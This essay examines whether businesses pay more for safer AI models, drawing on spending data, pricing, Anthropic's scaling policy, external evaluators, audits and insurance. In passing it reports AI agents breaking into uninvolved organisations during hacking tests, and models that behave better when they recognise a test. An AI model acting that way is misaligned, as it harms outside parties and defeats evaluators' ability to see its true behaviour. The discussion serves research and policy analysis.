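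OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT, announced in January, gave household users another reason to leave. It may have contributed to the uninstalls in February, but it is a poor explanation for engineers choosing Claude Code over Codex.

Politics probably mattered more to people choosing an app than to companies choosing a supplier. Kharazian found no evidence that SpaceXAI's business sales would suffer because of Musk's relationship with the Trump administration, even after the Democrats' election victories in November. But individual users can influence what their employers buy. Anthropic says in its share prospectus, quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that people who have used Claude "become advocates within their organizations". People who downloaded Claude in protest in February could have persuaded their employers to buy it in April.

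If that happened often, the dispute did earn Anthropic business customers, but the effect would be spread over several months and almost impossible to separate from ordinary growth. Anthropic's growth had slowed by summer, from 2.5 points in May to 1.4 in June and 1.1 in July.

### Comparing the prices of similar models

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it tested how much extra businesses would pay. The model's price was $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the customer sends and $50 per million that the model produces (Fortune, 2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls Fable the best model on the market, but says it cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, which was also very capable.

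Whatever made businesses willing to pay more for Claude Code in the winter did not persuade most of them to pay double for Fable in the summer. During its first month back on general sale, Fable made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25 percent of those they bought from OpenAI. Kharazian concluded from Fable's sales that there was an upper limit on what businesses would spend.

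Anthropic's customers mostly chose its cheaper models. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models, in which the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent and Fable for 8 percent. Ramp's own article gives Fable 11.4 percent, probably because the counting method differs. The cheaper Opus 5, released in late July, also soon overtook Fable, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

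Fable accounted for 6 percent of tokens and 11.4 percent of spending, which implies that businesses paid about twice as much for a Fable token as for the average token from Anthropic's other models. Reputation can't explain that gap, because Anthropic makes all of these models. Customers who paid more were presumably paying for a more capable model.

List prices are a poor measure of what a customer pays for AI, so comparing the list prices of two equally capable models from different developers won't reliably show a safety premium. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 300,000 tokens to finish a job, while another costs $5 per million and needs 700,000. The job costs $3 with the first model and $3.50 with the second, so the model with the higher list price is cheaper to use. One of Kharazian's colleagues found that an update to an Anthropic model would triple the token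 cost of any request that included an image. A customer who sent many images would have paid much more at the same price per token.

Large customers may not pay the list price. Kharazian reports in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that customers had more bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic and could get discounts, according to people who had seen contracts with the two companies. If Anthropic gives larger discounts than OpenAI, its premium is smaller than list prices suggest.

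Anthropic differs from OpenAI in its reputation for safety, but also in speed, reliability, writing style, usage limits, storage of customers' data and what its programming tools can do. With only these two companies to compare, even perfect data on prices paid would not show which differences buyers were paying for. Adding Google and SpaceXAI would help only a little because so many features differ. In the online storage example, a fifth plan was enough to separate trust from phone support because those were the only two features in doubt.

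### Cheaper tokens and cheaper models

Businesses became more careful with money during 2026. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price they paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. Kharazian reports a further fall of 21 percent in one month that autumn.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices, and customers also moved to cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Some businesses told Ramp they had made a standard model the company-wide default because it was good enough and cost less.

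When usage shifts from advanced models to standard ones, the average price falls even if no developer changes its prices. Suppose an advanced model costs $1.50 per million tokens and a standard one costs 50 cents. If the advanced model's share of usage drops from 53 percent to 45 percent, the average price falls from $1.03 to 95 cents, or about 8 percent.

A fall in the average price doesn't rule out a reputation premium. If Claude fell from $1.20 to 72 cents while an equally good rival fell from $1 to 60 cents, Claude would still cost 20 percent more. But companies that switch models to save a few cents per million tokens are unlikely to ignore a large premium for long. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid for what they used, according to Freedom Bunker, so a customer who finds Claude too expensive can spend less on it the same day.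 In September, spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13 percent on Ramp.

Kharazian mentions trust as one advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic have over Chinese developers, whose models are often much cheaper. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June only 5.8 percent of the businesses that spent money on AI used platforms that offer these models, and 93.2 percent of those also paid Anthropic. If companies pay extra to avoid Chinese models, the premium goes to every American developer they trust enough, so it gives Anthropic no advantage over OpenAI.

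The survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* linked trust in AI to whether people would pay for it, but not to how much they would pay. Ramp's data on businesses look similar. Many more companies are paying Anthropic, but there is little sign that they will accept a much higher price.

### When a safeguard puts customers off

Fable 5 was expensive, and Anthropic's policy of keeping customers' data for 30 days was another disadvantage for some of them. Stored logs help the company catch misuse because a single request often looks harmless. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask for one piece of code on Monday and another on Thursday, from different accounts. The company can spot the pattern on Thursday only if it still has Monday's request.

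Banks, hospitals and other regulated companies have good reasons to want zero data retention instead. A record that no longer exists can't leak, and some of these companies have strict duties of confidentiality. Retaining data as a safeguard protects other people from misuse of the model, but the customer accepts a slightly higher risk that its own data will leak.

*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* cites Kharazian as saying that data retention rules had hampered Fable's adoption. The article says the Trump administration imposed these rules, whereas Anthropic had presented data retention as its own safety measure. Customers might blame Anthropic less if the government was responsible, but they would have the same reason to avoid the model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to data retention,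 along with disappointing models and a strong new one from OpenAI.

Other explanations for Fable's slow start are at least as plausible. Gizmodo attributes it to price. The model had also been on sale for only a few days in June when the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign users, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone until 1 July. Companies might hesitate to build products on a model that could go offline for weeks. Anthropic could find out how much the logs mattered by comparing customers who already had zero data retention with those who didn't. Both groups faced the same price and the same interruption, so much lower take-up among customers with zero data retention would suggest that the logs put them off.

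Anthropic later changed the product, under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The change suggests that regulated customers care enough about their own data to influence how a developer designs its safeguards, but it is not evidence of a safety premium, even if sales improve. Suppose a bank would pay $300,000 a year extra for Fable's greater ability but puts the cost of having its data stored at $400,000. It buys a different model. If a new arrangement cuts that cost to $100,000, the bank will buy Fable and pay up to $200,000 extra, but it is paying for ability. The new arrangement only reduces a drawback. Participants in the privacy-label experiment, by contrast, bid for the protection itself.

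### Sales after an accident

If customers reward safety, they should also punish a lack of it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with the test. This seems like the kind of accident that would most damage a developer's reputation for safety.

Ramp reported that OpenAI's share of business customers rose by 0.09 percentage points in August, or roughly 60 businesses out of 70,000. The next month, Ramp put the share at 40.6 percent for September, up 1.12 points, which implies that it had revised the August figure from 39.8 to about 39.5 percent. That revision was more than three times as large as the reported August rise, so OpenAI's share may have fallen slightly that month.

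But a serious loss of customers would still have been visible in the data. If 5 percent of OpenAI's customers had left in one month, instead of the usual 4 percent, its adoption would have dropped by about 0.4 points. September's gain also came after OpenAI published its report on the attack in late August, and by then businesses knew more about what had gone wrong.

Ramp's measure counts a business as a customer however little it spends, so it can miss a fall in spending. Suppose 100 companies each pay OpenAI $1,000 a month, and after an accident half of them cut their spending to $200. OpenAI would lose 40 percent of that revenue, but all 100 companies would still count as customers. This doesn't seem to have happened. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI said its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI was trying to raise money when it made this claim, but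 a doubling would be hard to reconcile with a widespread loss of trust.

New products may have hidden a smaller penalty. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and began selling GPT-6 Astra in September, and both seem to have been popular. Some customers might have left over the attack if the models had been worse. If so, they cared about safety, but less than about getting a better model.

High switching costs are a less convincing explanation for their loyalty. Kharazian says moving between OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming tools costs very little and that the two companies' contracts are not particularly restrictive. The companies that spend most on AI already use several developers, so they can move work between them without signing new contracts. Switching can be much harder when a model is part of a complicated system, as the armed forces found when they tried to remove Claude. But that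 difficulty should delay customers from leaving rather than make OpenAI's business revenue grow.

Customers who wanted a safer supplier may also have had no obvious alternative. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A bank that read about both companies' accidents could reasonably have concluded that AI agents in general were the problem. The accidents may have damaged a reputation that all developers share, like the reputation of German carmakers, without changing which developer customers preferred.

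Anthropic probably had the most to lose. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that failures by AI agents could damage business customers' trust, and notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. Yet Anthropic's share of business customers hardly moved in August either. Customers seem to forgive even failures that affect them directly. In the spring, Kharazian complained of frequent outages, usage limits and worse results from Claude, but Anthropic kept gaining customers.

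The victims of these break-ins were mostly outsiders, so the muted reaction fits the argument that customers have little selfish reason to pay for strangers' safety. It is weaker evidence of how customers would react to accidents that hurt customers. If an agent had leaked the files of 50 banks, other banks might have reacted differently.

### What Anthropic told investors

A share prospectus is useful evidence of how a company really views its reputation, because investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, links the company's legal structure to its commitment to "safety and responsibility". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

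Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds that the company may lose a material amount of revenue. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal panel upheld the government's designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the case was still undecided in October.

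These warnings don't show that the refusal was bad for business overall. Companies list everything that might go wrong in this part of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they have no reason to mention customers they gained. But the warnings illustrate how a principled act can improve a company's reputation with some buyers and harm it with others. A defence contractor that admires Anthropic may still choose another supplier because it can't risk its government work.

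Mowshowitz, who read the whole document, thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and so played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If its executives believed that customers paid extra for that willingness, they would have had a good reason to emphasise it to investors. But they may just as well have thought that talk of catastrophe would frighten investors.

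### How to isolate a safety premium

A convincing test would change only what customers know about safety. A cloud company that sells models from several developers could run one. It would choose two models of similar ability and show a random half of its business customers an independent safety rating next to each model's price, much as the search engine in Pittsburgh showed shoppers privacy ratings. It would also offer a discount on the safer model to a random half of the customers who see the ratings and a random half of those who don't.

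The discount lets the company estimate the rating's value in money. Suppose 40 percent of customers choose the safer model when they see neither the rating nor the discount, 45 percent when they see only the rating, and 45 percent when they get only a 10 percent discount. The rating would then be worth about as much to the seller as a 10 percent price cut. Neither programming skill nor politics could explain the difference, since both groups would see the same models and read the same news. The company would need about 1,500 customers in each of the four groups to reliably detect a gap of five percentage points, so only a large cloud provider could run the test.

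The rating should also separate risks to the customer from risks to everyone else. Some customers would see only a score for how well the model protects their data and avoids costly errors, and others only a score for how well it resists criminal misuse. If only the first score changed what people bought, developers would have a commercial reason to prevent leaks but little to prevent catastrophes.

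The cloud company should follow its customers for at least a year, because a business may choose the safer model for a small trial and then move most of its work to the cheaper one. It should record how much they spend as well as which model they choose, to avoid the gap in Ramp's figures. Customers would also have to believe the rating, so whoever awarded it would need a reliable way to assess each model's safety.

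## Can the safety claims of AI developers be checked?

Outsiders can check some of AI developers' safety claims, but usually only as far as the developers let them. Anyone can read a company's promises and see when it changes them, but finding out whether it keeps them generally requires inside access. Specialists can measure how a model behaves in tests if the developer lets them use it. Accidents are easiest to check when they harm somebody outside the company, who has no reason to keep quiet.

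A buyer who might pay more for the safer of two models also needs to be able to compare them. An accurate report on one developer is of limited use to her if nobody has examined the other in the same way.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

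The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could originally loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, a footnote also allowed this if a rival was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

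On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it only recommends that developers protect their most capable models from theft by hostile states. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons.

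In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and can't yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies and whether it is in the lead.

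The company's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that the company's thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that they are harmless, but passing doesn't show that they are dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic also says that governments have acted slowly and that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

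Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to pay for expensive safeguards or pause. Any company that decides when its own promises apply has the same incentive.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that in making the change Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. He credits the company with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, suspects a commercial motive, and says Anthropic dropped a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. She also thinks the policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary chatbot errors. A bank might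 agree, since ordinary errors are more likely to cost it money.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it won't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, buyers who believed the old promise to pause had been trusting it too much, and the change only made this obvious.

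### What a revisable promise is worth

A promise is still worth something to a customer even if the company can later change it. Suppose a bank would pay $300,000 a year for a safeguard, and after each year there is a 20 percent chance that the developer will withdraw it. Over three years, the bank would have the safeguard for an average of 2.44 years, so the promise is worth $732,000, compared with $900,000 if the safeguard were guaranteed.

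But developers are most likely to withdraw a safeguard when it becomes expensive or a rival pulls ahead, which may also be when the danger is greatest. If nine-tenths of the benefit to the bank would come in one dangerous year, and the developer withdraws the safeguard just before that year, the bank gets only a tenth of the benefit it hoped for.

Openness about policy changes limits the harm they can do to customers. Anthropic promises to publish any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes, so a customer who objects can leave or renegotiate. A bank can also write a safeguard into its contract, and the developer then can't change it without the bank's agreement. Contract terms work well for a promise not to store data, but a promise to pause development would be much harder to enforce this way, because no single customer could easily show what it had lost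 when the developer carried on.

Outsiders can easily check some of Anthropic's newer promises. Every three to six months, it has to publish a Risk Report with its overall assessment of the dangers of its models, and anyone can see whether it has. About once a year, it also pays for an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though the review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

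Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is harder to judge because the company sets the goals and decides whether it has met them. One goal was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The claim may well be true, but Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result.

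A company can also pause without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows people's intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to an accident. Outsiders will be able to see the delay, but not how much safer it made the model.

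Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution, but only weak evidence that they reward it. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have excited investors more than the delay did. The shares had also been trading for less than a month, so there was little record of how much they normally moved. In any case, the rise doesn't show that customers will pay more.

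### What tests of a model can show

Developers usually publish a system card when they release an important model. This document describes the model's abilities and how it behaved in safety tests. Outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, also test some models.

Evaluators can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by watching it succeed in a test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions or more attempts might have changed the result. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic (2026) also says it is becoming harder to rule out that its models have crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, and that its judgements are more subjective than it would like.

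Outside evaluators sometimes disagree with the developer. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR's objection doesn't show that the risk was high, but it is useful to buyers because they would learn nothing from a reviewer that always agreed with Anthropic. METR could examine the argument only because Anthropic gave it material that isn't public.

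Safety scores can also be misleading because a model may score higher just by being more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found that the two rose together on many of the tests. A developer could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. A bank may not mind why a model makes fewer mistakes, but a safety rating built from such tests would mostly repeat the ability rankings that buyers already have.

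More capable models have since caused a different problem, because they are better at noticing when they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in September 2025 the model said it suspected a test about 13 percent of the time. Anthropic found that it generally behaved unusually well after saying so. When researchers suppressed some of the internal patterns linked to this awareness, the model mentioned tests less and in some cases behaved worse. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

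Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13 percent of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave 8.7 percent of the time, close to the true rate. If it recognises 90 percent, they will see it misbehave only 1 percent of the time. A later model that recognises more tests could therefore score much better without being any safer, much as Volkswagen's diesels did well in emissions tests but polluted more on the road.

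Evaluators may also test the wrong version of a model. Until recently, they often saw models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in making this case because it offers to do this work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

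### Counting accidents

Buyers can learn from an accident how a model behaves outside tests, but most accidents inside a company become public only if the company reports them. Hugging Face could disclose the attack on its own systems, but when an agent deletes its developer's files, there is no outside victim to report it.

Courts and regulators can force companies to reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may successfully dispute these allegations. But if the case goes to trial, outsiders could learn more about the company's safety than from years of system cards.

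Even a complete list of incidents would not show which developer is safer unless we also knew how much people use each developer's models. Suppose one company reports 40 accidents in 100 million tasks and another reports 10 in 10 million. The first has more accidents but a lower rate, 0.4 per million tasks against 1 per million. Now suppose the first company finds 80 percent of its accidents and the second finds only 20 percent. The true rates are then 0.5 and 5 per million, so the second company's accident rate is ten times as high, although it reported a quarter as many accidents. If buyers punish companies for the number of incidents they report, companies have a reason to stop looking for them.

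### Ways to make checking easier

Several schemes could make it more likely that a developer is caught breaking its promises. In the online storage example, raising the yearly chance of detection from 2 percent to 30 percent would cut the lowest price that keeps the company honest from $20 to $10.67. But that assumes customers always hear about a detected breach and leave. If evaluators published only half of what they found, and customers noticed only half of what was published, the yearly chance of customers finding out would be 7.5 percent and the lowest price that keeps the company honest would be $12.67.

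| Scheme | What someone checks | Who pays or chooses the checker | Could a buyer compare two developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside a developer | Models in training, safeguards and internal records | The developer chooses | Not yet, because their tasks differ |
| Graded audits | Safety and security across the whole company | Probably the developer | Partly, if the auditors publish their findings |
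| Yearly audits in Illinois | Safety at frontier developers | Probably the developer | Only if the audits are public and use the same tests |
| EU enforcement | Whether developers obey the AI Act | The public | Mostly by seeing who breaks the law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages AI | The company | Hardly, because companies pass or fail |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the company behind it | The company | Hardly, for the same reason |
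| Insurance | The chance and cost of a claim | The insurer, from what customers pay | Yes, if the price depends on the model |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to its employees', and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for OpenAI. Evaluators with this access can watch a model during training and read the records behind a company's claims.

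Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR therefore can't check directly whether Anthropic protects a particular bank's files, which might be what the bank cares about most.

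Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can remove narrowly defined confidential information. METR can publicly disagree with a removal. These rights matter because Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's analysis of chemical and biological weapons, still needs permission to publish.

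Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a developer they evaluate. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Not charging developers avoids the problem TRUSTe had, which was that it lost money whenever it turned a customer away. But METR still depends on developers' permission, and a company that dislikes its findings could choose another evaluator next time.

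In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them, and whether anyone would notice.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A buyer would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was serious.

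The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If evaluators don't have time to look, a developer could hide something without deceiving them.

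METR works at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is in a good position to compare them. But at OpenAI it is studying alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run of a particular kind, while at Anthropic it is assessing risks more broadly, which makes comparison harder. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take specific safety claims and publicly report whether each one is true. If two developers made the same claim and the same evaluator tested both, a buyer could compare the results.

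### Audits with grades

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders with secure access to private information verify developers' claims and judge their practices against agreed standards. Auditors would examine models' behaviour, computer security, the use of models inside the company, and how its leaders make decisions about safety. Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, has founded an institute to promote such audits.

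The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks using methods that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for frontier AI, and Fortune compares it to the outside testing that developers already allow.

Buyers could easily misunderstand these levels, because a higher level means that the auditors can be more confident in their findings, not that the developer is safer. A thorough audit might find serious faults at one company while a brief audit finds none at a more dangerous one, so buyers would need to see the findings as well as the level. A high level could still reassure them, as a good guarantee does, because a careless developer has more to fear from a thorough audit.

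Developers have been less ambitious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, but says they complement a company's internal processes and don't replace them. Financial audits don't replace internal processes either, and investors still insist on them.

### Audits required by law

Most outside checks are voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can refuse them. Illinois plans to require annual audits from 2028, which could give buyers their first regular evidence about companies that would never have volunteered. The audits will help buyers compare prices and safety only if buyers can read the results and the auditors ask each company similar questions.

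California's registry of AI auditors can help buyers recognise a qualified auditor, but it doesn't include assessments of AI developers. If the registry is easy to join, it could also give weak auditors undeserved credibility, as the TRUSTe seal did for careless websites.

The European Union can go further than either state. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These checks are publicly funded, so the Commission doesn't lose a client when it finds a fault.

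The threat of a fine may do more to keep developers honest than the threat of losing a few customers. But regulators mainly look for violations of the law. If neither of two developers has been fined, a buyer can't tell whether one is much safer than the other or whether the Commission has yet examined them.

### Certificates for business buyers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Before awarding a certificate, an auditor checks that the organisation has suitable procedures for tasks such as identifying risks and assigning responsibility. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is useful to a buyer, such as a bank, that needs evidence that a supplier is well organised. But the standard sets no limit on how often a model may leak data or make a mistake, so two certified developers could have very different records on both.

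AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, relates more closely to what customers might lose. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI. Auditors review a company's procedures and test its agent, for example by trying to make it reveal private data. Many of the companies that want the certificate build products on other developers' models, so a pass may show that a company added good safeguards of its own but reveal little about the developer of the underlying model.

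Both certificates probably make it easier to sell to large companies, but neither gives a seller much reason to do more than pass. If every serious supplier has one, it becomes a condition of doing business.

### Letting insurers set a price

Insurance premiums could give buyers a dollar figure for comparing the safety of AI models. The bank that was choosing between two models expected to lose $800,000 a year from leaks with Model A and $200,000 with Model B. If an insurer made the same estimates and added 25% for its own costs and profit, it would charge the bank $1 million a year to cover Model A and $250,000 to cover Model B. The bank could then pay up to $750,000 a year more for Model B without judging the safety of either model itself.

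An insurer also has a better reason to be accurate than a certifier. A certifier that approves a careless company still keeps its fee, whereas an insurer that charges a careless company too little has to pay the claims. The insurer can demand tests before it offers cover and raise the price after an accident.

Insurers set prices from past claims, but AI models change too quickly to build up much of a record. By the time an insurer has several years of claims from one model, most customers have moved to another. The insurer may then charge the same for every well-known model, which would give buyers no reason to choose the safest.

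Accidents may also happen to many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks that use Model B, each with a 0.5 percent chance per year of a $40 million leak. If the leaks are unrelated, the insurer would pay an average of $20 million a year and very rarely face more than a few claims. But if a single flaw in the model caused leaks at all 100 banks, it could owe $4 billion in a single week. An insurer worried about this will limit its cover or charge far more than the average loss.

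Insurance would also leave out much of the harm to other people, because an insurer will consider that harm only if the victims can successfully sue its customers. A policy that pays for the bank's own losses favors a model that protects the bank.

### Would compulsory standards remove the premium?

A law that made every developer equally safe would eliminate the premium, as would a successful race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, although the developers that have invested most in safety might be expected to oppose strict rules. His proposal fits his hope that rivals will copy Anthropic, but he also has a commercial reason to want them to bear the same costs.

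The objection holds for rules that make all developers equally safe, but most rules only set a minimum. A legal minimum can increase the premium if it comes with audits that buyers trust. In the bank example, Model B's safety was worth up to $600,000 a year, but the bank was only 25 percent confident in it, so it would pay only $150,000 extra. Suppose a new law requires the developer of Model A to cut its yearly risk of a leak from 2 percent to 1.25 percent. Model B's advantage is then worth at most $300,000 a year. But if the audits raise the bank's confidence in Model B to 90 percent, the bank should pay up to $270,000 extra.

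A stricter law would shrink the premium. If Model A's risk had to fall to 0.75 percent, the bank should pay at most $90,000 more for Model B, even with the same confidence. The developer of Model B would be worse off, but the bank and its customers would be safer whichever model it chose.

If auditors announced only that every AI developer had met the minimum, buyers would have no reason to pay more for one that had done much better. Published grades, like those for restaurants in Los Angeles, would give them a reason, at least for risks they care about. But buyers might ignore even an excellent grade for preventing catastrophes that would mostly harm other people, so the legal minimum would have to provide most of the protection against those.
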